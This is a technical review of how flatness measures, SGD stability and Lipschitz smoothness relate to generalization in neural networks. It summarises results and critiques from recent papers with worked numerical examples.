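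They then trained image networks with a term in the loss that rewarded a large κ. On CIFAR-10, validation accuracy stayed at around 60%, compared with about 78% at best without the term. On a 100-class subset of the ImageNet photographs, the figures were about 38% and 43%. When they removed the term partway through training, accuracy recovered, and on CIFAR-10 κ dropped from 2,210 to 1.9. Two small language models showed a similar pattern. By contrast, penalizing neural collapse, the tendency of a network's features to form one tight cluster per class, left accuracy unchanged.

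Han and colleagues call flatness necessary in their title but "potentially necessary" in the text, which is closer to the evidence. A network with 60% accuracy on ten classes still generalizes far better than chance. The intervention also changes more than flatness. By the formula above, κ is large when the weights are large and the predicted probabilities are spread across the classes, so the extra term favours uncertain predictions on the training data. Han and colleagues note that this conflicts with the cross-entropy loss. That conflict may have lowered the accuracy.

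Opazo found a further problem. To save computation, Han and colleagues had used an upper bound on κ instead of κ itself:

B = ‖W‖² · ‖h‖² · (1 − Σ_k p_k²),

where ‖W‖² is the sum of all squared weights in the last layer. Adding the same vector to every w_k raises all class scores equally, so softmax gives the same probabilities and κ does not change. B, however, can grow without limit. It passes the layer-rescaling test and fails this one. Even switching to the standard convention of setting one class's weights to zero doubles B on average.

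Opazo tested how this affects training, using 45 pairs of networks. The two networks in each pair made the same predictions, but a shared vector made B 100 times as large in one as in the other. After a single training step with the B term, the predictions differed in every pair. In five image networks trained from end to end, some class probability differed by at least 0.99. When Opazo removed the shared vector from the formula, the predictions in each pair still matched after training. The 100-fold difference was deliberately extreme. In ordinary training of the same kind of image network, the shared vector inflated B by only 10 to 12% at first, and weight decay then reduced the excess, so the defect may not have distorted the original experiments much.

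The longer runs bear more directly on Han and colleagues' conclusion. On CIFAR-10, Opazo's networks with the B term trailed their controls by 10.6 percentage points on average. They recovered after the term was removed, but planned changes to the optimizer took effect at the same time. In delayed generalization, a network first fits its training data and only then lags on test data. Three of the five runs fitted the training data but never fell ten points behind on the test data, and the other two fell behind without having fitted the training data. The term therefore seems to have hindered learning as a whole rather than delayed generalization. Opazo's single-author preprint leaves open whether flatness as measured by κ is necessary.

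Han and colleagues respond to *A Modern Look at the Relationship Between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023), a critique by Maksym Andriushchenko and others. They argue that many criticisms of flatness concern measures that rescaling can change or whose link to the geometry is unclear, but accept that nobody yet knows how the recent critiques apply to relative flatness.

### Better networks at sharper minima

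Mason-Williams and colleagues report results that seem to show the opposite. Their simplest experiment used 100 points on two concentric circles, with one class on each circle. They trained a small network from 100 different initializations and repeated this with the circles closer and closer together. Every network classified every test point correctly, yet both κ and a second rescaling-invariant measure, the Fisher–Rao norm, rose as the gap between the circles narrowed. A tight boundary between classes takes larger weights or leaves more points near the boundary, and either can raise κ. In this task, the correct boundary is tight, so a higher κ may reflect a harder problem, and comparing values across datasets is unreliable.

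They also trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10 with several common methods for improving generalization, including data augmentation and sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which lowers the loss at the worst nearby setting of the weights. Each condition had ten runs with matched starting weights and data order. The plain networks were the flattest, with κ = 35, but had only 72.0% test accuracy. SAM raised κ to 75 and accuracy to 79.4%. With augmentation and SAM together, κ was 4,971 and accuracy was 90.8%.

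Part of that difference probably comes from how closely the networks fitted their training data. All networks were trained for the same number of passes through the data, but not to the same loss. The reported figures imply a training accuracy of 100% for the plain networks and 97.7% for those with augmentation and SAM. κ falls towards zero as a network's predictions on its training examples approach certainty, so a less complete fit raises it. Jiang and colleagues avoided this confound by excluding augmentation. It is a smaller concern when comparing plain training with SAM alone, because both reached 100% training accuracy, though their training losses may still have differed. In that comparison, κ was twice as high with SAM, and test accuracy was seven points higher.

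The same team also found that κ may fail to show that a network has learned nothing about the true classes. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with random labels, then computed κ on the original training set. κ was 47 for the network trained on entirely random labels and 34 for the one trained on true labels, which had 90.8% accuracy. By this measure, the random-label network was about a hundred times flatter. The Fisher–Rao norm did separate the two cases, rising from 0.03 with true labels to 283 with random labels, but its formula uses the loss on the correct labels, which the random-label network had never seen. Counting each network's errors on those labels would also have separated them.

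If Han and colleagues claim that every well-performing network has a low κ, these results contradict them, because one network has κ = 4,971 and 90.8% accuracy. If they claim that directly rewarding a high κ makes a given network worse, there is no conflict, because Mason-Williams and colleagues used SAM and augmentation, which improve the network in ways that happen to raise κ. The two teams' κ values are also not on a common scale, because one team used the bound B and the other used the original definition.

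### The size of the perturbation

Some of the disagreement may arise because the measures use perturbations of different sizes. Cheng and colleagues compared very small perturbations with large ones. They paired each of four adaptive sharpness measures with each of four complexity measures, giving sixteen pairs. For each pair, they took every two networks of which one was both flatter and less complex, and calculated how often that network had the larger generalization gap. This contradiction rate would be about 50% if the measures predicted no better than chance.

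For ResNet-18 without batch normalization (layers that standardize the activations), pairing the trace of the adaptive Hessian with the norm of the weights gave a contradiction rate of 49.5%, no better than guessing. Replacing the Hessian trace with S(0.5) lowered the rate to 3.4%. The choice between averaging over directions and taking the worst one mattered much less. The lower rate with S(0.5) fits the earlier ranking study, whose best measure also involved moving the weights until the training error visibly rose. The Fisher–Rao norm and κ, by contrast, use only derivatives at the minimum.

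The choice of complexity measure mattered most when the team pooled networks from different architectures and optimizers. In one such pool, S(0.5) with the norm of the weights had a contradiction rate of 27.0%. The rate fell to 6.6% when they replaced the norm of the weights with the "function norm", the overall size of the class scores on a fixed set of inputs. No pair of measures worked well for one architecture, a WideResNet without batch normalization, where S(0.5) with the function norm still had a contradiction rate of 31.3%.

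These rates come from an easier test than the earlier scores, which look far worse. The test leaves out every pair in which one network is flatter and the other less complex, and it concerns the gap in cross-entropy loss, not in error rate. Doubling all of a network's class scores doubles the function norm without changing any prediction. On a test image where the correct class trails a single rival by 5 points, it also raises the loss from about 5 to about 10. The function norm can therefore predict the loss gap because it reflects overconfidence, even among networks with identical test error.

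Taleghani and colleagues derived an exact version of relative flatness for convolutional networks that average their features over the whole image before classifying. They report a strong positive correlation between their measure and the generalization gap across several families of image networks. The trace in their formula depends on the network's probabilities and features but not on the labels, so tests of this measure need to control for the fit to the training data, as they do for κ.

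### Testing a flatness measure before relying on it

The first check, which takes a few minutes, is whether the measure is invariant to rescaling. It starts by merging any batch normalization into the neighbouring weights, as Jiang and colleagues did. The next step, in a trained ReLU network, is to multiply the incoming weights and bias of some hidden units by 10, divide their outgoing weights by 10, confirm that the outputs are the same up to rounding error, and recompute the measure. For a softmax classifier, a second test adds the same vector to every row of the last layer's weight matrix, which also leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged. If the measure changes in either test, differences between networks may reflect only which of many equivalent sets of weights each network has.

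A measure can pass this check and still fail to predict test error, as the random-label networks show. The second check is whether anyone has validated the measure on networks that differ in the same way as yours. If your candidates differ mainly in dropout, the relevant figure from the 2019 study is 0.148, not 0.484. If they differ in augmentation, that study has no evidence either way. Similarly, validation on small image classifiers is weak evidence that a measure can rank language models.

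If no published study is suitable, you can run your own on a sample of your networks for which you have test labels. You can stop training them all at the same training loss, or at least record the loss, and compute τ between the measure and the test error. With 20 independently trained networks, a measure unrelated to test error will produce a τ beyond ±0.32 about one time in twenty, so a τ closer to zero is weak evidence that the measure predicts test error. You can then compute τ for the training loss and for the obvious rule of thumb on the same networks. If either does as well as the flatness measure, you can use it instead, since it takes less computation.

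## What is proved about smoothness in the input

Flatness is an unreliable guide to test error, but under certain conditions it limits how steeply a network's output changes with its input. This limit must depend on the size of the inputs, because the one-parameter model f(x; θ) = θx was flat in θ but steep in x when its training input was small. It must also depend on the size of the weights that multiply the input.

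### From a flat minimum to small input gradients

Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, obtain such a limit from the first layer. Write that layer's weights as a matrix W₁ and let z = W₁x. The rest of the network is some function of z. Suppose that the output is a single number, and let g be the vector of its derivatives with respect to z. The chain rule then gives

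∇_W₁ f = g xᵀ and ∇ₓ f = W₁ᵀ g.

The gradient in the weights has size ‖g‖·‖x‖. The gradient in the input has size at most ‖W₁‖·‖g‖, where ‖W₁‖ is the most that W₁ can stretch a vector. Eliminating ‖g‖ gives

‖∇ₓ f‖ ≤ ( ‖W₁‖ / ‖x‖ ) · ‖∇_W₁ f‖.

The inequality holds for every nonzero input and every setting of the parameters, trained or not. For the model θx with x = 0.1 and θ = 10, the ratio θ/x is 100 and the derivative with respect to θ is 0.1. The inequality therefore limits the slope in x to 100 × 0.1 = 10, which equals the actual slope.

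Flatness comes in through an average over the training set. Take the squared loss, (1/2n)·Σ(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)². Its Hessian has one part that depends on the gradients of f and another that is multiplied by the errors f(xᵢ) − yᵢ. The errors are zero when the network interpolates, so the trace of the Hessian equals the average of ‖∇_θ f(xᵢ)‖² over the training examples. Squaring the inequality and averaging gives two bounds:

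(1/n) Σ ‖∇ₓ f(xᵢ)‖² ≤ C · (1/n) Σ ‖∇_W₁ f(xᵢ)‖² ≤ C · Tr(H), with C = ‖W₁‖² / minᵢ ‖xᵢ‖².

The first-layer bound, in the middle, is unchanged by the layer rescaling that makes ordinary sharpness unreliable. Rescaling by a factor of α multiplies ‖W₁‖ by α and divides ∇_W₁ f by α, so their product stays the same. The trace bound, on the right, also includes the next layer's gradients, which are multiplied by α, so it can become arbitrarily large.

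The model f(x) = abx, with first-layer weight a and a single training input 1 with label 1, shows the difference between the first-layer bound and the trace bound. Every solution satisfies ab = 1 and computes f(x) = x, so the squared input gradient is 1. The first-layer bound is a²b² = 1 at every solution. The trace bound is a²(a² + b²) = a⁴ + 1, which is 2 at (a, b) = (1, 1). It is 10,001 at (10, 0.1) and 1.0001 at (0.1, 10), although these two solutions have the same trace.

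Ma and Ying argue that training rarely produces such lopsided layers, because the difference between the squared sizes of adjacent layers changes little during training. In a fully connected network trained on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, ‖W₁‖ rose from 1.03 to 2.26 in 20,000 steps and was only 2.27 after 50,000. When they varied the step size and batch size for this network and for a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, solutions with smaller parameter gradients also had smaller input gradients.

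The inequality is useful because it explains why a training method that tends to find flat minima might also produce smooth functions. It isn't needed to measure an input gradient, since backpropagation gives the gradient directly with about the same amount of computation.

That explanation depends on the squared loss. With cross-entropy, near-certain predictions on the training examples lower both the trace and the relative-flatness measure κ, so the minimum can be very flat even if the class scores change steeply with the input.

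Ma and Ying extend their result from the training inputs to nearby ones by treating a change in the input as a change in the weights. The first layer gives the same result for the input x + v as it would for x if its weights were W₁ + W₁vxᵀ/‖x‖². This changes the weights by at most ‖W₁‖·‖v‖/‖x‖. If the parameter gradient stays moderate when the weights change by that much, the input gradient stays moderate around x. Ma and Ying assume that the trained network meets this condition, and their bound on test error also requires an assumption about how close fresh inputs lie to the training data.

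### What random batches add

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes each step from a random batch of B examples, so stability is a stricter requirement for SGD than for full gradient descent.

Suppose there are 50,000 training examples, the step size η is 0.1 and the batch size B is 20. Let a be the derivative of the output with respect to one weight. Stability under full gradient descent requires the average of a² over the examples to be at most 2/η = 20. If a is zero on every example but one, it can be as large as 1,000 on that one. SGD draws that example about once in 2,500 steps, and each time the step multiplies the weight's distance from the minimum by 1 − ηa²/B, which is −4,999. SGD therefore cannot stay at this minimum, although full gradient descent can.

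Ma and Ying generalize this with a condition called k-th order linear stability. It replaces the loss near the minimum with its quadratic approximation and requires the k-th moments of the distance from the minimum to stay within a constant multiple of their starting values. They prove that, for every weight j,

(1/n) Σᵢ aᵢⱼ^(2k) ≤ 2^k · B^(k−1) / η^k,

where aᵢⱼ is the derivative of the output on example i with respect to weight j. For k = 1 this is the limit of 2/η again. For k = 2, the largest possible derivative in the example falls from 1,000 to about 141, and as k increases it approaches √(2B/η) = 20. Through the first-layer inequality, these limits also restrict how steep the function can be at a few exceptional training inputs. Larger steps tighten the limits, as do smaller batches when k is above 1.

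The resulting guarantees are loose because each limit applies to a single weight. With a million weights and a step size of 0.1, the case k = 1 only keeps the trace below 20 million. If ‖W₁‖ is 2.27 and every input has length 10, the root-mean-square input gradient can still be about 1,000, which is steep enough for the function to go from 0 to 1 over a distance of 0.001. Higher values of k reduce the dependence on the number of weights, but they require stability of a higher order. Observing that SGD converges in typical runs doesn't establish this stability, because rare large deviations can still make the high moments grow.

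### Stable minima with one input

Much stronger results exist for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units and a single number as input. In *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks*, Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) study these networks on regression tasks with noisy labels. They drop the interpolation assumption that Ma and Ying need and consider any minimum whose largest Hessian eigenvalue is at most 2/η.

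The function computed by such a network is a chain of straight segments. Its first-order total variation is the sum of the absolute changes in slope where the segments meet. If the slope goes from 0 to 3 and then to −1, the changes are 3 and 4 and the variation is 7. Qiao and colleagues prove that a weighted version of this sum is at most

1/η − 1/2 + a term that grows with the label noise and the network's error.

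The weights are small near the ends of the data, so changes in slope there contribute little. Raising η from 0.1 to 0.4 lowers the first part of the limit from 9.5 to 2. In the experiments, larger steps produced functions with fewer bends, until the function became too simple and the error rose again.

This limit prevents a stable network from fitting noisy labels exactly. Suppose 1,000 inputs are spaced 0.001 apart and their labels contain independent noise of size about 1. An interpolating function needs slopes of around 1,000 between neighbouring inputs, and its slope has to change at most of them. The variation in slope is then about a million, or n² for n inputs, so 1/η has to be about that large too. Qiao and colleagues prove that gradient descent cannot settle at an interpolating solution unless the step size is of order 1/n² or smaller, however many hidden units the network has.

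They also prove that the generalization gap shrinks to zero as n grows, if the error is measured strictly inside the range of the data. If the training loss is also below the noise level, the mean squared difference between the network and the true function falls as n^(−4/5), ignoring logarithms. That rate is close to the best that any method can achieve for functions of bounded variation, and it means that a hundred times more data reduces the error by a factor of about 40. The theory doesn't guarantee that gradient descent will reach a training loss that low, although it did in their experiments.

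### Neural shattering in higher dimensions

The same stability condition gives much weaker guarantees when the network has more input variables. In *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality*, Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2025) traced this weakness to hidden units that are active on very few training examples.

Each hidden unit has a direction u of length 1, a threshold t and a strength a, which is the product of the sizes of its incoming and outgoing weights. The unit is active on inputs with u·x > t. Liang, Qiao and colleagues prove that every stable network satisfies

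Σⱼ |aⱼ| · g(uⱼ, tⱼ) ≤ 1/η − 1/2 + (R + 1)·√(2L),

where L is the training loss and no input is longer than R. The weight g depends on the training inputs. On the active side of the unit's boundary, it is the product of three factors: the squared fraction of training inputs on that side, their average distance from the boundary, and a factor between 1 and √(1 + R²). The same calculation for the inactive side gives a second value, and g is the smaller of the two.

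If a unit is active on 1% of the training inputs, the square of that fraction is 0.0001, compared with 0.25 for a unit active on half of them. With the other factors equal, the first unit can be 2,500 times stronger under the stability condition. A network can therefore meet the condition with very strong units, as long as each is active on only a few examples. Liang, Qiao and colleagues call this neural shattering.

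If the inputs are uniform on a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions, g is roughly (1 − |t|)^(d+2). Moving a unit's boundary from t = 0.5 to t = 0.9 reduces g by a factor of 5³ = 125 in one dimension and 5¹², or about 240 million, in ten. More of the inputs also lie near the surface in high dimensions. The outer tenth of the radius contains 10% of the inputs in one dimension and 65% in ten.

The proof of the lower bound constructs functions that are hard to learn but satisfy the stability condition. A rough calculation, ignoring constants, gives the right rate:

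1. Slice caps of height ε off the ball. About ε^(−(d−1)/2) of them fit without overlapping, and each contains a fraction ε^((d+1)/2) of the inputs.
2. Give each cap one ReLU unit that is active only there and rises to 1 at the surface. Its strength is 1/ε, so it adds (1/ε)·ε^(d+2) = ε^(d+1) to the weighted sum.
3. All the caps together add only ε^((d+3)/2), so the stability condition allows any combination of these units to be present or absent.
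4. Choose ε so that a typical cap contains about one training example, which means ε = n^(−2/(d+1)). A single noisy label cannot reliably show whether the cap's unit is present, so every learning method gets a sizeable share of the caps wrong.
5. The caps together contain a fraction ε of the inputs, so the mean squared error is of order n^(−2/(d+1)).

Liang, Qiao and colleagues prove this lower bound for d above 1. They also prove that the generalization gap of every stable network is at most of order n^(−1/(2d+2)), ignoring logarithms, so stable networks generalize given enough data. Halving the lower bound takes 2^((d+1)/2) times as much data, which is 45 times as much in ten dimensions and about 10¹⁵ times in a hundred. For networks that minimize the training loss plus a weight-decay penalty, the gap falls at least as fast as n^(−1/4) in any dimension, so halving that upper bound takes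 16 times as much data. The lower bound for stable networks falls more slowly than n^(−1/4) only above seven dimensions.

A lower bound of this kind concerns the worst functions that the condition allows, which gradient descent doesn't necessarily reach. In one experiment, it did reach such a function. The researchers trained a network with 2,048 hidden units on 512 noisy examples of a linear function of ten inputs, with a step size η of 0.9. The largest Hessian eigenvalue stayed around 2/η, and each unit ended up active on at most about 10% of the examples. The mean squared error was 1.105, close to the noise variance of 1, so the network had largely fitted the noise. With a step size of 0.01 and weight decay, the error was 0.055. Both the step size and the weight decay changed, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

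### How the arrangement of the data matters

Real inputs do not fill a ball evenly. *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability* (Liang, Cloninger and colleagues, 2025) examines how the result changes with the distribution of the inputs, again for networks with one hidden layer. It assumes only that the largest Hessian eigenvalue is at most 2/η, so the network need not be at a minimum.

If the data lie on a few flat pieces of dimension m, the rate depends mainly on m. For inputs uniform on a mixture of m-dimensional balls, the generalization gap is provably at most of order n^(−1/(2m+4)), regardless of the number of input coordinates. On each piece, a unit's output depends on its weight vector only through the vector's projection onto that piece, so the extra dimensions provide no new ways to isolate examples. In simulations with data on 20 lines, the error fell at nearly the same rate with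 10 input coordinates as with 500.

By contrast, the guarantee weakens as more inputs lie near the surface of the ball. If the fraction of inputs within ε of the surface is proportional to ε^α, the lower bound is n^(−2α/(d−1+2α)), which matches the earlier rate when α = 1. As α approaches zero, so does the exponent, and adding training data barely helps.

In the extreme case where every input has length 1, stability no longer prevents memorization. A plane can separate any point on a sphere from all the others in a finite set, so a network can use one hidden unit per example and fit any labels exactly. Each unit then affects the loss on only one of the n examples, and its contribution to the curvature is divided by n. Liang, Cloninger and colleagues prove that if no label exceeds D in size, the largest Hessian eigenvalue of such a network is at most 1 + (D² + 2)/n. The 1 comes from the output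 bias, which all the examples share. With n = 1,000 and D = 1, the bound is 1.003, so gradient descent could settle at this solution with any step size up to about 1.99, even if the labels were random.

This is worth checking in practice, because scaling every input to the same length puts the data on a sphere. In an experiment with 50 input coordinates and noise of variance 1, the error against the true function was 1.02 for inputs spread over a sphere and 0.07 for inputs on 20 lines.

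The researchers also compared 30,000 images from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with 30,000 Gaussian random inputs, using the same function to label both. The network soon interpolated the Gaussian data, but on MNIST it resisted overfitting for tens of thousands of steps. Within MNIST, prediction errors were larger at images of low half-space depth. The depth of a point is the smallest fraction of the data on one side of any plane through it, so a plane through a low-depth image can have almost all the data on one side. Real data can therefore be much more favourable than the uniform ball, but the advantage may not extend to unusual inputs. The proofs do not cover deeper networks.

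### The law of robustness

The stability results give upper limits on how irregular a network can be. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove a lower limit that applies however the network was trained. If a network with p parameters fits n noisy labels in d dimensions more closely than the noise level, then, ignoring constants and logarithms,

K ≥ √( nd / p ),

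where K is its global Lipschitz constant. MNIST has n = 60,000 training images of d = 784 pixels. For a network with p = 1,000,000 parameters, nd/p is about 47, and the bound is about 6.9. Lowering it to 1 would take 47 million parameters, although 60,000 are usually enough to satisfy 60,000 equations.

The proof combines a bound for a single function with a count of the functions a network can compute. In high dimensions, a function with a small Lipschitz constant takes nearly the same value on most inputs, so it is unlikely to match random labels. The probability that one fixed function with constant K fits n random labels of +1 and −1 is at most about exp(−nd/K²). A network with p parameters can compute about exp(p) distinguishable functions, again ignoring logarithms. The probability that any of them with constant K fits all the labels is therefore at most about exp(p − nd/K²), which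 is tiny unless K² is at least about nd/p.

The theorem makes four assumptions:

- The inputs are independent draws from a distribution that satisfies isoperimetry, which means that every function with a small Lipschitz constant stays close to its average with high probability. Gaussian inputs and inputs uniform on a sphere qualify when scaled to a typical length of about 1, and so do mixtures of a limited number of such distributions.
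- The labels lie between −1 and 1 and contain noise, so that even the best possible predictor has a mean squared error σ² above zero.
- The network's mean squared training error is at most σ² − ε, for some positive ε.
- The parameters are bounded, and the output changes at a bounded rate as they change.

In the formal theorem, the square root is multiplied by ε/(512√c), where c measures how well the input distribution satisfies isoperimetry. With ε = 0.1 and c = 1, this factor alone reduces 6.9 to about 0.0013, and a logarithm inside the square root reduces it further. So the law describes how the limit scales with n, d and p, but it doesn't give a useful minimum for a particular network.

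Applying the theorem to MNIST also requires a guess about the noise, because few of the digits are mislabelled. Bubeck and Sellke suggest treating the hard examples as noise and replacing the input dimension of 784 with an effective dimension between 15 and 150. Smooth fitting would then need about one to ten million parameters. They compare this estimate with experiments from 2018, in which accuracy under deliberate perturbations jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at around 3 million. They call the comparison "highly speculative".

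The law concerns the steepest slope anywhere in the input space. Bubeck and Sellke point out that a function can interpolate the data while its mean squared gradient is exponentially small, because the steep parts can occupy very little of the space. A function can therefore have small Jacobians at typical inputs and still have a large Lipschitz constant.

### Measured smoothness as networks grow

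The law allows a larger network to be smoother, but only experiments can show whether training makes it smoother. As networks grow, test error often falls, rises to a peak near the size at which they can just fit the training data, and then falls again, a pattern called double descent. Gamba, Azizpour and Björkman, in *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent* (2023), found that sensitivity to the input follows the same curve.

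They trained convolutional networks of different sizes on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes, and residual networks on CIFAR-10. They computed a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant from input Jacobians at the training images, and an upper bound that doesn't depend on which ReLU units are active. Both bounds peaked near the size at which the networks began to interpolate, and the lower bound behaved similarly on validation images and random inputs.

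The larger networks fitted the training data in less time, and their weights ended closer to their initial values. Gamba and colleagues suggest that this limits how complicated the function becomes. Since network size, training time and distance from the initial weights all changed together, we can't tell from the experiments which one makes the function smoother.

Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, also report double descent in both upper and lower bounds on the Lipschitz constant, in a study of several architectures and datasets. They describe the lower bound as remarkably faithful. If it is, an easily computed lower bound may be good enough for comparing networks.

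Both studies use networks from 2023 or earlier. Past the peak, the larger networks were smoother and more accurate, so ranking them by smoothness would give much the same order as ranking them by size. Showing that smoothness adds information beyond size would require comparing networks of the same size.

### Fitting the data as smoothly as possible

Another approach is to make smoothness the training objective. De Oliveira, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on Lipschitz-Minimal Interpolation*, consider the function with the smallest Lipschitz constant among those that fit every training label to within ε. They assume that each label is within ε of the value of a true function with Lipschitz constant K₀.

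The true function then fits the labels to within ε, so the smoothest fit has a constant of at most K₀. At the nearest training input to x, the two functions differ by at most 2ε. If that input is a distance r from x, each function changes by at most K₀r between the two points, so the error at x is at most 2K₀r + 2ε. If every possible input lies within a covering radius h of the training data, the error is at most 2K₀h + 2ε everywhere. Sufficiently flexible neural networks can come arbitrarily close to this guarantee.

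The covering radius h brings back the dependence on dimension. For N inputs drawn uniformly from a cube in n dimensions, h shrinks roughly as (ln N / N)^(1/n). Ignoring the logarithm, halving h takes 8 times as much data in three dimensions and about 1,000 times as much in ten.

The researchers tested the idea on a noise-free problem with three inputs and three outputs, using 527 training examples and 10,000 test examples. They built networks from layers that cannot increase the distance between two inputs, and scaled each network by a trainable constant. This constant is a certified upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. Spectral normalization makes such a layer by dividing its weight matrix by the matrix's spectral norm. The Sandwich layer, a more elaborate design, usually gives a tighter bound. The table compares these networks with ordinary ones of the same depth and width.

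| Network | Mean squared test error | Largest test error | Largest slope found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.28 | 2.95 | 76.1 |
| Ordinary, weight decay 0.5 | 0.0039 | 0.38 | 5.6 |
| Sandwich layers, bound minimized | 0.0012 | 0.34 | 4.6 |
| Spectral layers, bound minimized | 0.0007 | 0.29 | 5.1 |
| Sandwich layers, bound fixed at 4.33 | 0.0036 | 0.54 | 4.3 |

The ordinary network fitted the training data almost perfectly, but its test error was more than 200 times that of the Sandwich network with a minimized bound. Weight decay removed most of the difference. As de Oliveira and colleagues note, weight decay requires validation data to choose its strength and provides no certified bound.

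The smoothest network was not the most accurate. The steepest slope between any two training examples is 4.33, and this is therefore the smallest Lipschitz constant an interpolating function can have. The true function's formula gives a constant of about 5.3 on this domain, so a network limited to 4.33 cannot match it everywhere. The spectral network had the lowest test error, and its largest measured slope, 5.1, was the closest to the true constant among the networks with certified bounds.

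The guarantee is also much weaker than the measured performance. The domain has a volume of 320, so even if the 527 training inputs were spread as evenly as possible, some input would be at least 0.52 from the nearest one. With K₀ = 5.3 and no noise, the guaranteed maximum error cannot be lower than about 5.5. Over 10,000 test inputs, the largest error of the Sandwich network with a minimized bound was 0.34.

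## Why smoothness theorems do not yield a usable error bound

On a problem with only three input variables, the guaranteed maximum error for the Lipschitz-minimal networks of de Oliveira and colleagues was at least sixteen times the largest error they measured. Their guarantee requires every possible input to be near a training input. Theorems about average error require this only for nearly every input, but even that is hard to satisfy with hundreds of input variables.

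### How slow variation limits the error

Suppose that a network f interpolates its training data and that the correct answers come from a target function f*. If f changes by at most K₁ per unit of distance near the training inputs and f* by at most K₂, the argument behind de Oliveira and colleagues' guarantee shows that they differ by at most (K₁ + K₂)δ at any fresh input within a distance δ of a training input. Now let ε be the probability that a fresh input is further than δ from every training input, and let M be the largest size that either function can reach. Those remote inputs add at most 4M²ε to the average, so

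mean squared error ≤ 2(K₁² + K₂²)δ² + 4M²ε.

Ma and Ying derive K₁ from the stability of SGD instead of measuring it. Leaving out constants, their bound is

mean squared error ≲ n^(1/k)·δ² + ε·M²,

where n is the number of training examples and k is the order of linear stability. The factor n^(1/k) appears because stability limits only an average over the training set, the average of the 2k-th powers of the derivatives. One example could account for the whole average. Its 2k-th power could then be n times the limit, which makes its squared derivative n^(1/k) times as large. With 50,000 examples, this factor is 50,000 for k = 1 and about 3 for k = 10.

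The constants turn out to matter a great deal. In the full bound, the network's share of the first term is

2dC² · ( ‖W₁ᵀ‖² / minᵢ ‖xᵢ‖² ) · ( (2nw/B)^(1/2k) · √(2B/η) + 1 )² · δ².

Here d is the number of input coordinates, w the number of weights, B the batch size and η the step size. The constant C limits how much the derivatives with respect to the weights can grow near the solution, and the norms are built from 2k-th powers. For images of 784 pixels, a batch size of 20 and a step size of 0.1, the expression is 2 × 784 × 21² × δ², or about 691,000·δ², if C and the ratio of norms are 1 and k is large enough to bring the factor (2nw/B)^(1/2k) down to about 1.

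For labels coded as 0 and 1, always predicting ½ gives a mean squared error of ¼. The bound can fall below ¼ only if δ is below 0.0006. But if pixel values run from 0 to 1 in 256 grey levels, two images that differ by one level in one pixel are 0.0039 apart. With these values, the bound is informative only about fresh images that exactly duplicate a training image.

If the inputs spread evenly over a surface of dimension m, δ falls roughly as n^(−1/m), like the covering radius. The first term of the short formula then behaves like n^(1/k − 2/m), which shrinks as n grows only if k is greater than m/2 (Ma and Ying give the stricter condition that k be greater than m). For m = 20, the term falls only as n^(−1/10) even with unlimited k, so halving it takes about 1,000 times as many examples.

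### Counting cells

An older bound replaces distances with cells. Xu and Mannor (2011), in *Robustness and generalization*, divide the space of labelled examples into K cells. They call a learning algorithm robust if, whenever a training example and a fresh example share a cell, the trained model's losses on them differ by at most some amount v. For a loss between 0 and M, they prove that with probability at least 1 − β,

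generalization gap ≤ v + M·√( (2K·ln 2 + 2·ln(1/β)) / n ).

The expected error is the average loss in each cell, weighted by the cell's probability and summed over all cells. Replacing the losses on new examples in a cell with the training losses there changes the total by at most v. Replacing each cell's probability with the fraction of training examples in it changes the total by at most M times the sum of the absolute differences between the two. That sum exceeds λ with probability at most 2^K·exp(−nλ²/2), and solving for λ gives the square root, which we call the sampling term.

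Smoothness makes v small. If the loss changes by at most L per unit of distance, v is at most L times the diameter of a cell. For a classifier whose decision boundary stays at least γ away from every training input, v is 0 when the cells are narrower than γ. But making the cells narrower increases their number, and the sampling term grows with that number. The table shows the sampling term for cells of side 0.2 in a cube of side 1, with 50,000 training examples, β = 0.05 and M = 1.

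| Input dimension | Number of cells | Cell diameter | Sampling term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| 6 | 15,625 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 9.8 million | 0.63 | 16 |
| 784 | about 10⁵⁴⁸ | 5.6 | over 10²⁷¹ |

The bound is vacuous once there are more than about 36,000 cells, which happens at seven dimensions. These counts leave out the labels, but Xu and Mannor's cells contain input–label pairs, so ten classes multiply K by ten and raise the term for two dimensions from 0.03 to 0.08. At 784 dimensions, two images in the same cell can be 5.6 apart, so the cells are not small either.

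Another difficulty is that the certified upper bound on the constant L can be very large. *Gentle Local Robustness implies Generalization* (Than, Phan and Vu, 2024) cites an estimate of order 10⁴⁰ for VGG-19, an image network with 19 layers. This estimate is the product of the layers' norms, and the true constant may be far lower, but a proof has to use an upper bound that can be certified.

*Robustness Implies Generalization via Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds* (Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues, 2022) improves the sampling term. The new term depends mainly on the number of cells that contain a training example, and only logarithmically on K. If 50,000 examples occupy 100 of the 9.8 million cells, the term falls from 16 to 0.56. If each example has its own cell, it rises to about 50, so the improvement helps only when the data form a few tight clusters.

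Xu and Mannor also prove that a weaker form of robustness is necessary and sufficient for generalization. That result concerns the limit as the training set grows, so it gives no error bound for a particular network.

### Checking the covering condition

If inputs were spread uniformly over the ten-dimensional cube, the covering condition would fail in almost every cell. The 50,000 training examples can occupy at most 0.5% of the 9.8 million cells, so at least 99.5% of new inputs would fall in a cell with no training example. In 784 dimensions, two random points of the cube are typically about 11.4 apart, and the nearest of 50,000 training inputs is still about 10.4 from a new input.

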